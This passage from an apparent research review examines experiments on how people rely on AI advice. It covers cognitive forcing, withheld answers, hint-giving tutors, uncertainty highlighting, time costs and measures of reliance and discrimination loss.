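In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) measured both decisions and learning in three online experiments. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and three different questions relied on each fact. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help or feedback, and the third tested what they had learned from it.

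A simulated AI system called the Meal Assistant helped participants choose meals. In the first experiment, it showed a recommendation and an explanation together. In the second, participants chose a meal before they saw both, and could then change their choice. In the third, they saw only an explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to work out which meal this favoured.

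For comparison, the same participants answered other questions without the assistant. They then learned whether they had been right, and for some questions they also read an explanation.

The researchers measured improvement as a share of the maximum possible improvement, so someone who rose from 50% to 75% correct scored 0.5. If performance fell, they divided the drop by the starting percentage.

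| Help from the assistant | Improvement while helped | Learning afterwards | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback | Learning from feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own choice first, then both (268 people) | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

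All three kinds of help improved decisions, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced significantly more learning than right-or-wrong feedback. The researchers repeated the third experiment with new participants and reached the same conclusions. They infer that people read the explanation more carefully when they needed it to find the answer.

They based the third design on navigation research. In one earlier study, people who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also saw arrows at each turn, and learned more about the route.

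Gajos and Mamykina never compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a recommendation in the same experiment. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, but most in the third were paid. The repeat of the third experiment used only volunteers, so payment probably doesn't explain the result. The screen design might explain part of it, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal in the other versions.

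The last column of the table complicates the first premise. Participants chose between only two meals, so anyone told whether they were right also knew the answer. Yet people who received this feedback with an explanation learned about as much as those who had to work out the answer from the explanation. Being given the answer after an attempt therefore does not prevent learning.

But participants in the second experiment also saw the answer after an attempt, and they learned no more than with right-or-wrong feedback. The researchers suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on their own answer than to optional AI advice. Participants may also have accepted or rejected the recommendation without combining the explanation with what they knew.

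The assistant always gave correct advice, although the researchers told participants that it sometimes made mistakes. The experiments therefore did not test the third premise. If the assistant had claimed that avocados contain little fat, the people who read most carefully might well have chosen the wrong meal and remembered the false claim.

### Answers on request, after a first choice or after a wait

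Buçinca and colleagues tested whether making people think first helps them reject wrong advice. They showed 199 US adults pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI system suggested replacements, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing another.

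Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In one version of this design, they also saw a statement of the system's confidence when it was low. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs. In one, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they made their own choice before seeing it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image. Each participant used two of the study's designs, which included some that the researchers did not report.

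| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced how often people followed a wrong suggestion about which ingredient to replace. The share of other mistakes hardly changed, at 27% with immediate suggestions and 26% with cognitive forcing, so the people who stopped following wrong advice mostly chose correctly instead. This is the best evidence here for the third premise. But people without AI still did much better on the same questions, which means the AI misled many participants who could have found the right ingredient alone.

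The effect was smaller for the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. Participants followed the AI's entire wrong suggestion 30% of the time when they saw it immediately and 26% of the time with cognitive forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of fully correct decisions on these questions rose significantly, but only from 3% to 9%.

With cognitive forcing, people did better when the AI was wrong, but their overall performance did not improve, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that in those cases they chose the correct ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% with immediate suggestions. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss cancelled out most of the gain.

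People chose the AI's suggestion about 1.1 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong if they saw it immediately, and about 1.4 times as often with cognitive forcing. The higher ratio does not necessarily mean better judgement. This measure differs from the ARR because most participants did not record an answer before they saw the advice. People without AI found the right ingredient 42% of the time and would probably have made the AI's particular mistake less often than that, so paying less attention to the AI would raise the ratio even if people were no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

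The three cognitive forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so it remains unclear whether it works best to make participants request the answer, choose first or wait. None of the designs guarantees that participants think, because they can click the button immediately, guess, or look away for 30 seconds.

Withholding the direct answer may prompt more thinking in some people than in others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", the degree to which someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Cognitive forcing helped both groups find the ingredient to replace, the easier part of the task.

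Gajos and Mamykina found a similar difference in how much people learned from explanations given without recommendations. People high in need for cognition scored 0.388, compared with 0.255 for the others. The second premise therefore seems to hold better for people who like to think hard, and they may not be the people most inclined to overrely.

### The missing step in the logic and jar tasks

In the 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants who didn't get the direct answer had to match an argument to an option on the logic questions and finish a calculation on the jar questions.

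The second logic question concerned a supernova astronomers observed in 1987. Theory held that an explosion of that size should leave a neutron star, but sensitive instruments had found none, and the passage concluded that the theory was wrong. Participants had to choose the statement that most strengthened this argument. The right answer, option B, was that such instruments had detected neutron stars much farther away. If the instruments can detect more distant neutron stars, their failure to find one here is more likely to mean that none exists.

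As on the helmet question, the advice without the direct answer nearly revealed it. According to this advice, the argument would be stronger if the instruments were known to detect neutron stars "even at great distances", and only option B mentions distance.

Wrong advice can point to an option just as clearly as correct advice. In one example that included the answer, GPT-4o wrongly recommended option C, that the supernova was the first scientists could observe in progress. It argued that this gave them an unusually good opportunity to test the theory. Without the words "Option C", the argument would still fit only that option. Participants who received advice without the answer still followed more than a third of the bad advice on the logic questions.

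Readers can find this mistake by thinking it through, because the passage contains what they need. Observing the explosion in progress does not show that the instruments could have detected a neutron star afterwards. Withholding the answer in the logic task therefore left people with a little work that could lead them to the flaw.

Leaving the jar calculation unfinished gave people more work and made errors harder to find. The jar held 403 chickpeas, but one version of the advice led to an answer of 887. The mistakes came before the division that participants had to do themselves. The model had to estimate the jar's dimensions from a picture, and it ignored the air between the chickpeas.

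In one example of the jellybean advice, GPT-4o assumed that the beans filled only 65% of the jar. The same assumption would have reduced the chickpea estimate from 887 to about 580, much closer to the actual number. A participant who carefully completed the division would have reached 887 and might have trusted that answer more because they had worked it out themselves.

Many participants seem to have ignored the unfinished advice instead, and their confidence may help explain why. Their group was the only one in the jar task whose confidence rose significantly more after right decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after wrong ones. Bo and colleagues suggest that people who skipped the calculation may have realised that the advice could help them. The second premise would then fail, because withholding the answer led people to skip the advice.

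The contrast suggests leaving people a step that the model is likely to get wrong. A program could ask them to estimate the height of the jar and then do the division itself. Working on this uncertain part of the problem might help them notice if the model's assumption looked wrong. The experiment did not test such a design.

### Tutors that give hints

In education, a tool can improve students' work while they use it and leave them worse off without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics problems and later solved problems without AI. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary version of ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. A control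 group had only a textbook and notes.

During practice, students with GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than the control group's, and those with GPT Tutor 127% higher. Once they lost access, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a paper on the design of AI tutors, points out that students with the hint-giving GPT Tutor still learned no more than those with a textbook and notes.

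Most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. This supports the first premise, since many students used the ready answer to avoid solving the problem. The much higher practice grades with GPT Tutor did not lead to more learning, so performance with a tutor can be a poor guide to what students can do without it.

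The experiment does not isolate the effect of withholding answers. Teachers had contributed to GPT Tutor, and its hints led to far better practice grades than GPT Base's answers did. More accurate or better-designed help could explain part of the difference between the groups. The later test did not measure whether students had become better at spotting an AI system's mistakes.

*Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance* (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2023) tested four kinds of guidance on using a language model: a list of tips, example conversations, an exercise in planning the first question, and an instruction to solve a problem before refining the solution with the model. The first trial involved 145 students in a university database course. All of them had access to a GPT-3 tutor instructed never to give the solution, and 138 used it. Because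 every student had access to this tutor, the study cannot show what effect withholding the solution had.

Students told to solve the problems first averaged 56.9% on the homework, compared with 61.4% for those who were not. In the final exam two weeks later, which they took without the tutor, the two groups averaged 56.0% and 55.0% on the same topic. These results would be consistent with slightly lower scores during practice and no loss of learning. But each average had a standard error of about two percentage points, and Kumar and colleagues treat the results as exploratory.

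Kumar and colleagues' second study came closer to testing withholding. They asked 356 online participants to solve four school mathematics problems each with a GPT-3 chatbot. Some used the ordinary chatbot, and others used a version instructed to act as a teacher, explain concepts and guide students in an open-ended way. Performance did not differ significantly between the two chatbots (p = .37) or between types of guidance. The researchers write in their abstract that direct answers marginally improved performance, but this result gives that claim little support. The teacher version was not instructed to withhold the answer, and the study measured only performance with the chatbot, so it provides weak evidence about withholding and none about learning.

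More recent trials have found some benefits from AI tutoring. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics practice in which students aimed to get three answers in a row right. This goal alone did not improve scores on a delayed test. Adding AI tutoring produced only marginally significant gains, mainly on the material students had practised. The researchers conclude that a tutor's value depends on a structure that helps students learn from their mistakes.

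*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Harvard's AI physics tutor outperformed active learning in class. Its developers had given it the correct solutions and told it to be brief and reveal one step at a time. The comparison with a class doesn't show how much withholding the answer contributed.

Human tutors can withhold answers too. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave online mathematics tutors suggestions from an AI system during lessons. The tutors asked more probing questions, and their students were more likely to master the topics. Students of lower-rated tutors improved most, by 9 percentage points. The suggestions also changed the tutoring in other ways, such as by reducing generic praise.

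Hints can help people find answers, but that does not mean they work better than full answers. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) reports an exploratory study of 41 people in which participants with hints answered about 22% more questions than a control baseline. They rated only about 27% of the hints as informative.

People can also learn from help that shows how to solve a problem. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 people, in which the learning gain was 17% with help from ChatGPT, which included worked solutions, and 1.85% with no help. Unlike a bare answer, a worked solution may teach a method that people can use on the next problem.

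*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a direct test of withholding. It would compare students whose tutor explains solutions, students whose tutor has the same knowledge but gives only hints, and students with no tutor. Students would take a test without the tool two weeks after the teaching unit. This design would separate the effect of withholding from that of better prompts or correct solutions, at least for learning.

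### Study modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added similar features to their general chatbots, called study mode in ChatGPT, learning mode in Claude and guided learning in Gemini. These modes steer the model towards questions, hints and explanations in small steps, so that students do more of the work.

Students choose whether to use these modes, and those who want the answer can leave the mode or ask an ordinary chatbot. Students who use AI as a shortcut to answers have the least reason to turn on a study mode, although they would gain the most from it. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* reports that, in surveys of college students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 46% used AI this way and 54% used it to support their own reasoning.

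Developers usually give a tutoring model written instructions on how to teach, but the model may abandon them when a student keeps asking for the answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* describes a system in which a separate part of the program, rather than the model that writes the replies, decides at each turn whether the tutor may reveal the answer. An automatic check then enforces the decision.

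Strictly withholding answers creates a problem when a student remains stuck after several hints, because the student may need a fuller explanation. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, no earlier work had examined whether tutors that withhold answers change the help they give in this situation.

None of the trials described here tested the study modes of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The results from Turkey may not apply to these modes, because the researchers assigned each group a tool for practice. A student at home who tires of the hints can switch to a chatbot that gives the answer. A trial of a study mode would need to let students switch and record how often they do.

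## What the interventions cost in time and effort

People tend to stop using tools that slow them down. A student, for example, may leave a study mode for a chatbot that gives the answer. An intervention therefore has to prevent enough mistakes to justify the time and effort it takes.

### Relative advice time

In the 2025 experiment, Bo and colleagues timed both answers to each question and calculated the relative advice time:

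Relative advice time = time spent on the second answer / time spent on the first answer

Someone who takes 60 seconds to answer alone, then 30 seconds to read the advice and answer again, has a relative advice time of 0.5. Dividing by the time spent on the first answer allows for differences in how fast people read and decide, but it also makes the result depend on how long that answer took. If the same person had first guessed in 15 seconds, the same 30 seconds would give a ratio of 2.

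Bo and colleagues use this ratio to gauge how much people engaged with the advice, but it can't show what they were doing. People may spend 30 seconds reading a longer text, finishing a calculation, checking an argument or wondering what a colour means. On the helmet question, the advice without the direct answer was about 35 words longer than the control version. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, the extra words take about nine seconds to read, whether or not the reader thinks about them.

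The interventions may also have changed how long participants spent on their first answers. After a question or two, participants knew what kind of advice to expect, and those who found it hard to use may have spent longer answering on their own. Their ratio would then fall even if they spent as long on the advice as before.

### Times in the 2025 experiment

On the logic questions, participants spent much less time on the second answer than on the first because they had already read the passage. On the jar questions, they spent more time on the second answer on average. Bo and colleagues suggest that this was because the advice was longer. People can also guess the contents of a jar quickly, so the first answer takes little time.

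In both tasks, participants generally took longer when the intervention made the answer harder to extract. The disclaimer group's relative time was close to the control group's. The highlighting group took significantly longer than the control group, and the group with withheld answers took longest, with nearly double the control group's relative time in the jar task.

Even a doubled ratio probably meant a delay of no more than about a minute per answer. The median session lasted 9 minutes and 44 seconds and included eight answers and a short survey, so each answer took at most 73 seconds on average.

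Some people in the group with withheld answers seem to have spent this time reading advice they didn't use, getting as far as the unfinished division on the jars and then keeping their own guess.

The groups that took longer did not clearly rely on the advice more appropriately. Highlighting and withheld answers took more time without significantly raising the ARR in either task, while the disclaimer took little extra time and raised the ARR on the logic questions. But this comparison involves only four groups and doesn't show whether a person who spends longer on a piece of advice judges it better. Comparing fast and slow participants wouldn't settle this, because people also slow down when they find a question difficult.

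The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is harder to explain because it had little effect on time. A standing warning can improve judgement only by making people check more or check better. This one has 22 words and takes five or six seconds to read. If it added little more than that to the time people spent, they cannot have done much extra checking.

Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer may have added just enough friction to discourage habitual overreliance. This could explain why people followed less bad advice, but not why they also followed slightly more good advice. Some participants may have worked more carefully in the same amount of time, or a few may have checked at length without noticeably changing the group's result. The rise in ARR may also have been due to chance.

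### How people rated the advice

At the end of the 2025 experiment, participants rated three statements on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree): that ChatGPT's advice made them more confident, that it seemed accurate, and that it was helpful. All four groups gave favourable ratings on average, and the control group gave the highest on every statement. All three interventions lowered the helpfulness ratings, but only highlighting also lowered the confidence and accuracy ratings.

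Bo and colleagues worry that such interventions could make people more averse to LLMs in general instead of helping them judge the advice. They suggest their highlighting may have created too much uncertainty, and marking the most certain words in green might help. But half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong, so people who rated it less accurate may have been closer to the truth.

Ratings are also a poor indicator of reliance. People who used chatbots more often rated all three statements slightly higher (correlations of 0.12 to 0.14) but did not rely on the advice significantly more.

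In the 2026 experiment with medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant differences between displays in how people rated the system afterwards. The average may hide disagreement about the coloured words, which some participants described as an "attention guide" that showed where to check, while others found them distracting and called them "visual noise".

### Why highlighting took longer in only one experiment

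Villavicencio and colleagues also found no significant difference between displays in how long people took to answer. One likely reason is that they measured something different, the total time spent on each question, including reading the AI's answer, opening links and searching the web. Participants gave no earlier answer, so there was no baseline time for comparison.

A small delay is hard to detect in such a measurement. The study took 23.8 minutes on average, or just under three minutes for each of the eight questions, including the tutorial and questionnaires. If colours add 10 seconds, they lengthen a 30-second task by a third but a two-and-a-half-minute task by only 7%. That difference would be even harder to detect because some people searched the web and others did not. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed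 a smaller one.

People may also have saved enough time on checking to offset the time they spent reading the display. This could apply to the diagram of reasoning steps, since people who saw it clicked fewer links and searched less than the baseline group. Twelve of the 48 people with the diagram did not verify the answers, compared with five who saw a percentage for the whole answer and four who saw coloured words. Some of those who did not verify the answers said that they trusted the AI or that its answer already seemed complete. This explanation works less well for coloured words, which did not significantly reduce checking.

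The colours may have been easier to work with in the 2026 experiment, where participants could raise the threshold until only the most uncertain words stood out. Participants in the 2025 experiment could not adjust the colours. They also had to weigh the highlighted advice against their own first answer, which may have taken longer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same highlighting with and without a first answer.

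### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people often accept AI advice without checking it because they weigh effort against benefit, though not necessarily consciously. They can accept the advice, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. Checking the advice or doing the task alone takes more effort, and people do so only if the expected benefit seems worth it.

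Vasconcelos and colleagues think an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task without the AI. They think many earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations in them didn't do this. For example, when people have to answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's written explanation may take about as much effort as reading the passage.

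One study used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze, and when its suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall. A person could check the AI by following the path and looking for a crossing, which is much easier than solving a large maze.

The first study had 340 participants. Half solved easy mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), and the other half solved hard ones (50 by 50). The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Without a highlighted path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, as the account predicts. Highlighting the path made no notable difference in easy or medium mazes but reduced overreliance in hard ones. In an exploratory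 analysis, it also raised accuracy in hard mazes.

The researchers had expected the path to help in medium mazes too, but it did not. Perhaps people could still solve those mazes alone without much trouble. But to predict results instead of explaining them afterwards, the account needs a threshold for how hard a task must be before an explanation helps. The result for hard mazes also rests on few decisions per person, because participants in that condition saw half as many mazes as the others and only three wrong suggestions each.

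Four further studies changed other costs and benefits:

| What the researchers studied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the explanation was to understand (two studies) | 340 and 286 | Easier explanations reduced overreliance more |
| Payment for correct answers | 114 | Higher pay reduced overreliance |
| The value people placed on explanations, in money | 76 | People valued explanations more when they were easier to understand or the maze was harder |

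One of the harder explanations was a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", that people had to trace through the maze themselves. Two of the easier ones made mistakes more obvious. One ended the highlighted path at the wall it crossed, and the other turned the path blue beyond that point. The five samples add up to 1,156 people, but the paper gives a total of 731, so some of the studies must share participants and are not fully independent.

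Mazes suit this account unusually well because anyone who follows the line carefully can find the mistake, and the simulated AI's line always showed exactly where it had gone wrong. The researchers also let people practise with the AI first and told them whether each practice answer was right. A mistake in a maze is visible where the line crosses a wall, but a language model's explanation of a medical answer has no such visible sign. In the 2026 experiment, even people who checked carefully often failed to find the mistake, so reducing the effort of checking would not have been enough.

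Bo and colleagues see their results as support for the cost-benefit account. It fits the jar task well, because the bonus hardly justified the work of finishing the division. If the researchers split the maximum bonus of $0.26 equally between the eight answers, a correct answer earned about 3 cents. The basic payment came to about 13 cents a minute, so the bonus was worth about 15 seconds of work. A participant who needed half a minute to divide 461 by 0.52 would not have gained by it, even if certain to win the bonus.

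This account may also explain why the three interventions affect people differently. A disclaimer leaves checking as hard as before. Highlighting makes checking easier only if it marks mistakes, and withholding the answer makes both good and bad advice harder to use.

### Differences between people

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing worked best for people who enjoy mental effort. One explanation, based on the cost-benefit account, is that thinking feels less burdensome to these people, so a small push may be enough to make them examine the advice, while others need a stronger reason.

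Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing as a change in how much time or effort people save by not thinking. Someone who can accept an answer at once saves time by not thinking about the problem, but if they have to wait 30 seconds anyway, thinking during the wait doesn't delay them. Thinking still takes effort, though, so people who dislike effort may wait the full 30 seconds without benefiting.

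According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants in the meal experiment performed best in the conditions they least preferred and least trusted. Lower trust may have been reasonable, since the simulated AI was wrong in a quarter of cases. But a company that chooses features by user satisfaction would tend to remove the effective ones.

Bo and colleagues distinguish between people who try to find the best answer when making decisions, people who settle for one that seems good enough, and people who try to spend as little time as possible. They suggest that the last group may be especially likely to overrely on LLMs, whose advice looks complete. An intervention that takes longer to use may therefore put off the people who most need it.

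### An invented example: seconds against mistakes

Suppose an intervention adds 15 seconds to every answer a person reads, or 25 minutes per 100 answers. The model gets 10 of those 100 answers wrong. The person accepts six of the wrong answers without the intervention and four with it. But the intervention also makes them reject one more right answer and replace it with a wrong one. They therefore spend 25 extra minutes per 100 answers to make one fewer mistake.

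Whether an intervention is worth the time and effort depends on how long a mistake would take to correct. A wrong film year in a message to a friend might take a minute, but a wrong quantity in a company's order might take 10 hours.

| Per 100 answers | Trivial mistake (1 minute) | Costly mistake (10 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Time the intervention takes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Time saved by avoiding one mistake | 1 minute | 600 minutes |
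| Overall result | 24 minutes lost | 575 minutes gained |

The intervention breaks even if each mistake it prevents would have wasted 25 minutes. One that prevented as many mistakes but added only one second per answer would break even at 100 seconds per mistake, so a disclaimer has to save much less time than a withheld answer to be worth using.

If a more accurate model gets only two answers in 100 wrong, and people react to good and bad advice at the same rates as before, the intervention prevents 0.4 mistakes per 100 answers but causes about 1.1 by making people reject right answers. People then lose time and make more mistakes, so the intervention is a net loss no matter how serious each mistake is.

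Whether an intervention is worth the time it takes depends on how many mistakes it prevents, minus those it causes. The experiments do not provide a reliable estimate of that number, and accuracy did not change significantly in either the 2025 or the 2026 experiment. If an intervention prevents no more mistakes than it causes, even a few extra seconds per answer are wasted.

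## Why less overreliance did not mean better reliance

People can reduce their overreliance by following less advice, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. They then reject more bad advice, but also more good advice. The interventions in the 2025 experiment made people more cautious, but the evidence that they improved judgement is weak.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

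*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes between the loss from relying on AI too much or too little and the loss from relying on the wrong advice. It defines a person's reliance level as how often they go with the AI when the two disagree. Overreliance means a reliance level above the one with the best expected result, so it describes a person's general habit rather than a single decision.

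In the earlier invented example, someone follows 70 of 100 good pieces of advice and 50 of 100 bad ones, and so makes 120 right decisions. If they have enough information to tell good advice from bad every time, a perfect judge with the same information would make 200 right decisions by following only the good advice. Always following the AI, or always ignoring it, would give 100. The framework expresses each loss as a share of the gap between 100 and 200.

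The person followed 120 pieces, 20 more than the perfect judge. A perfect judge who had to follow 120 would take all the good advice and 20 pieces of bad, and make 180 right decisions. The two losses are therefore:

Reliance loss = (200 − 180) / (200 − 100) = 0.2

Discrimination loss = (180 − 120) / (200 − 100) = 0.6

Now suppose a warning makes the person follow a sixth fewer of both the good and the bad pieces, leaving about 58 good and 42 bad. They follow a total of 100, as many as the perfect judge, so the reliance loss is zero. But they make only 116 right decisions, four fewer than before the warning, and the discrimination loss rises to 0.84.

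The framework's developers used it to reanalyse a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered LSAT questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations did not improve performance, and suspected that they caused overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the main analysis assumed an ideal judge who could learn from every detail of the data, including chance patterns. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

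Another reanalysis covered an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Everyone in the 2025 experiment also answered on their own first, which may have removed some excess reliance before any intervention could.

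The framework assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it suits the logic questions better than the jar questions, where people could choose a number between the two. Its developers also acknowledge that, in practice, a change that reduces one loss will probably affect the other.

### The difference between good and bad advice followed

Calculating these losses for the 2025 experiment would require data on individual answers, but the published rates allow a simpler measure, the share of good advice people followed minus the share of bad advice they followed. This difference is 0 for someone who can't tell good advice from bad and 100 points for a perfect judge. In the invented example, the warning lowers it from 20 points to 16, although the warning doesn't single out any answer as suspect.

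| Good advice followed minus bad advice followed | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic questions | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |
| Jar estimates (weight of advice above 0.5) | 19 points | 21 points | 22 points | 0 points |

These figures are calculated from the rates that Bo and colleagues published and have not been tested for significance. For the logic questions, a rough calculation that treats all answers as independent puts the standard error of each intervention's change from the control group at about 11 points, so even the disclaimer's 17-point gain could be due to chance.

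Highlighting came closest to pure caution on the logic questions, where it gained only 4 points over the control group. Withholding the answer gained 11 points on those questions but eliminated the difference on the jars.

How the groups rank on the jars also depends on what counts as following the model. If any move towards the model's figure counts, all three interventions do better than the control group, with differences of 10 to 16 points compared with 6 points for the control group. If only full adoption counts, the control group's difference is 15 points, compared with 7 for highlighting and 1 for withheld answers. An intervention that improved judgement should show a more consistent advantage across the two definitions.

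### The break-even point

Whether caution pays depends on how much of the advice is bad. If an intervention makes people refuse more bad advice but also more good advice, it produces more right decisions than no intervention when

share of bad advice × gain > share of good advice × loss

Here the gain is the rise in the share of bad advice refused, and the loss is the fall in the share of good advice followed. Both shares of advice refer only to cases where the person and the model disagree, so they add up to 1. The two sides are equal when

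share of bad advice = loss / (loss + gain)

For highlighting on the logic questions, the break-even share of bad advice is 14 / (14 + 18), or about 44%. For withheld answers, it is 8 / (8 + 19), or about 30%. The disclaimer has no break-even point there, because people who saw it followed slightly more good advice and less bad advice. On the jars, withholding the answer at the middle threshold reduced how often people followed good advice by 35 points and bad advice by 16, so it would help overall only if more than 69% of the advice were bad.

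In the experiment itself, about 70% of disagreements on the logic questions involved bad advice. The best possible score was 26.1 percentage points above participants' unaided score, so the model's advice would have helped in 26.1% of all cases, or about 30% of the 87.1% that were disagreements. At that rate, the control group made about 51 right decisions per 100 disagreements, and the other groups made between 59 and 62.

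This count makes caution look better than it is, because rejecting wrong advice qualifies as the right decision even if the person's own answer is also wrong. Someone who ignored the model completely would have made the right decision in 70 of 100 disagreements, more than any of the four groups, but would have answered only 36% of the questions correctly.

### Why caution costs more with a better model

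As a model improves, people are more often the ones who are wrong when they disagree with it, so rejecting its advice does more harm. The table shows the effect for people who, like the participants, get 36% of five-option questions right on their own. The calculations are based on the assumptions that people's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, that all wrong answers are equally likely, and that people follow good and bad advice at the rates published for the logic questions.

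| Model's accuracy | Bad advice among disagreements | Highlighting: change in right decisions per 100 disagreements | Withheld answer: change per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | +4 | +7 |
| 80% | 25% | −6 | −1 |
| 95% | 6% | −12 | −6 |

Under these assumptions, highlighting no longer has a net benefit once the model is right more than about 63% of the time, and withholding the answer no longer has one once the model is right more than about 76% of the time.

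However, people may not keep following advice at the same rates. If they noticed a model was usually right, they might follow it more readily whichever display they saw, and the harm done by caution would change.

The break-even points are also uncertain because they depend on losses that were not statistically significant. If the true loss from highlighting were 5 points instead of 14, its break-even point would be 22%, and if the loss were 25 points, it would be 58%. If there were no loss, highlighting would be worthwhile however accurate the model was. The calculation shows which quantities a designer needs to know about an intervention, but the experiment was too small to estimate them reliably.

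### Confidence after right and wrong decisions

People who feel less sure after a mistake might check again, which could compensate for poor judgement. In the 2025 experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, before and after the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the model than when they had made the right one (p = .02, all groups combined). Of the individual groups, only the highlighting group showed a significant difference (p = .03), even though highlighting was meant to make people less sure of doubtful advice.

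Bo and colleagues interpret the overall result as poor calibration, but there may be a simpler explanation. People generally became more confident when they followed the model, and a rough calculation from the published rates suggests they had followed it in about three-quarters of the wrong decisions and a third of the right ones. Confidence could therefore have risen more after wrong decisions even if bad advice was no more reassuring than good advice.

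A fairer comparison includes only people who followed the advice. On the logic questions, the disclaimer group was the only one whose confidence rose significantly less after following bad advice than after following good advice (p = .04). In the other two intervention groups, confidence tended to rise more after bad advice, but the difference was not significant. The disclaimer may have made some people examine the argument, but its p-value is close to the threshold and comes from one of many comparisons.

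In the jar task, confidence rose more after right decisions than after wrong ones only in the group with withheld answers. This difference was not significant among people who had relied on the model, so it seems to come from those who ignored good advice and remained unsure.

### Sources and contradictions

People can judge an answer better if they get evidence about that particular answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of evidence in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*: links to sources and contradictions within an explanation. In their study, 308 US adults answered difficult two-option questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta's answers were right half the time and came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

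| What came with the answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without any support, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered it with wrong ones by 10, which is the pattern to expect from better judgement. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = .002).

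Because this was a one-stage study, these rates include agreement by coincidence. But each participant saw every combination, and questions were assigned at random, so coincidence doesn't explain why sources had opposite effects on right and wrong answers.

The benefit came even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Another 45 clicked every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly in 37.0% of cases when they clicked on a source and 24.2% when they had sources but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so the sources may not explain the whole gap. Even those who clicked usually ended up agreeing with the wrong answer.

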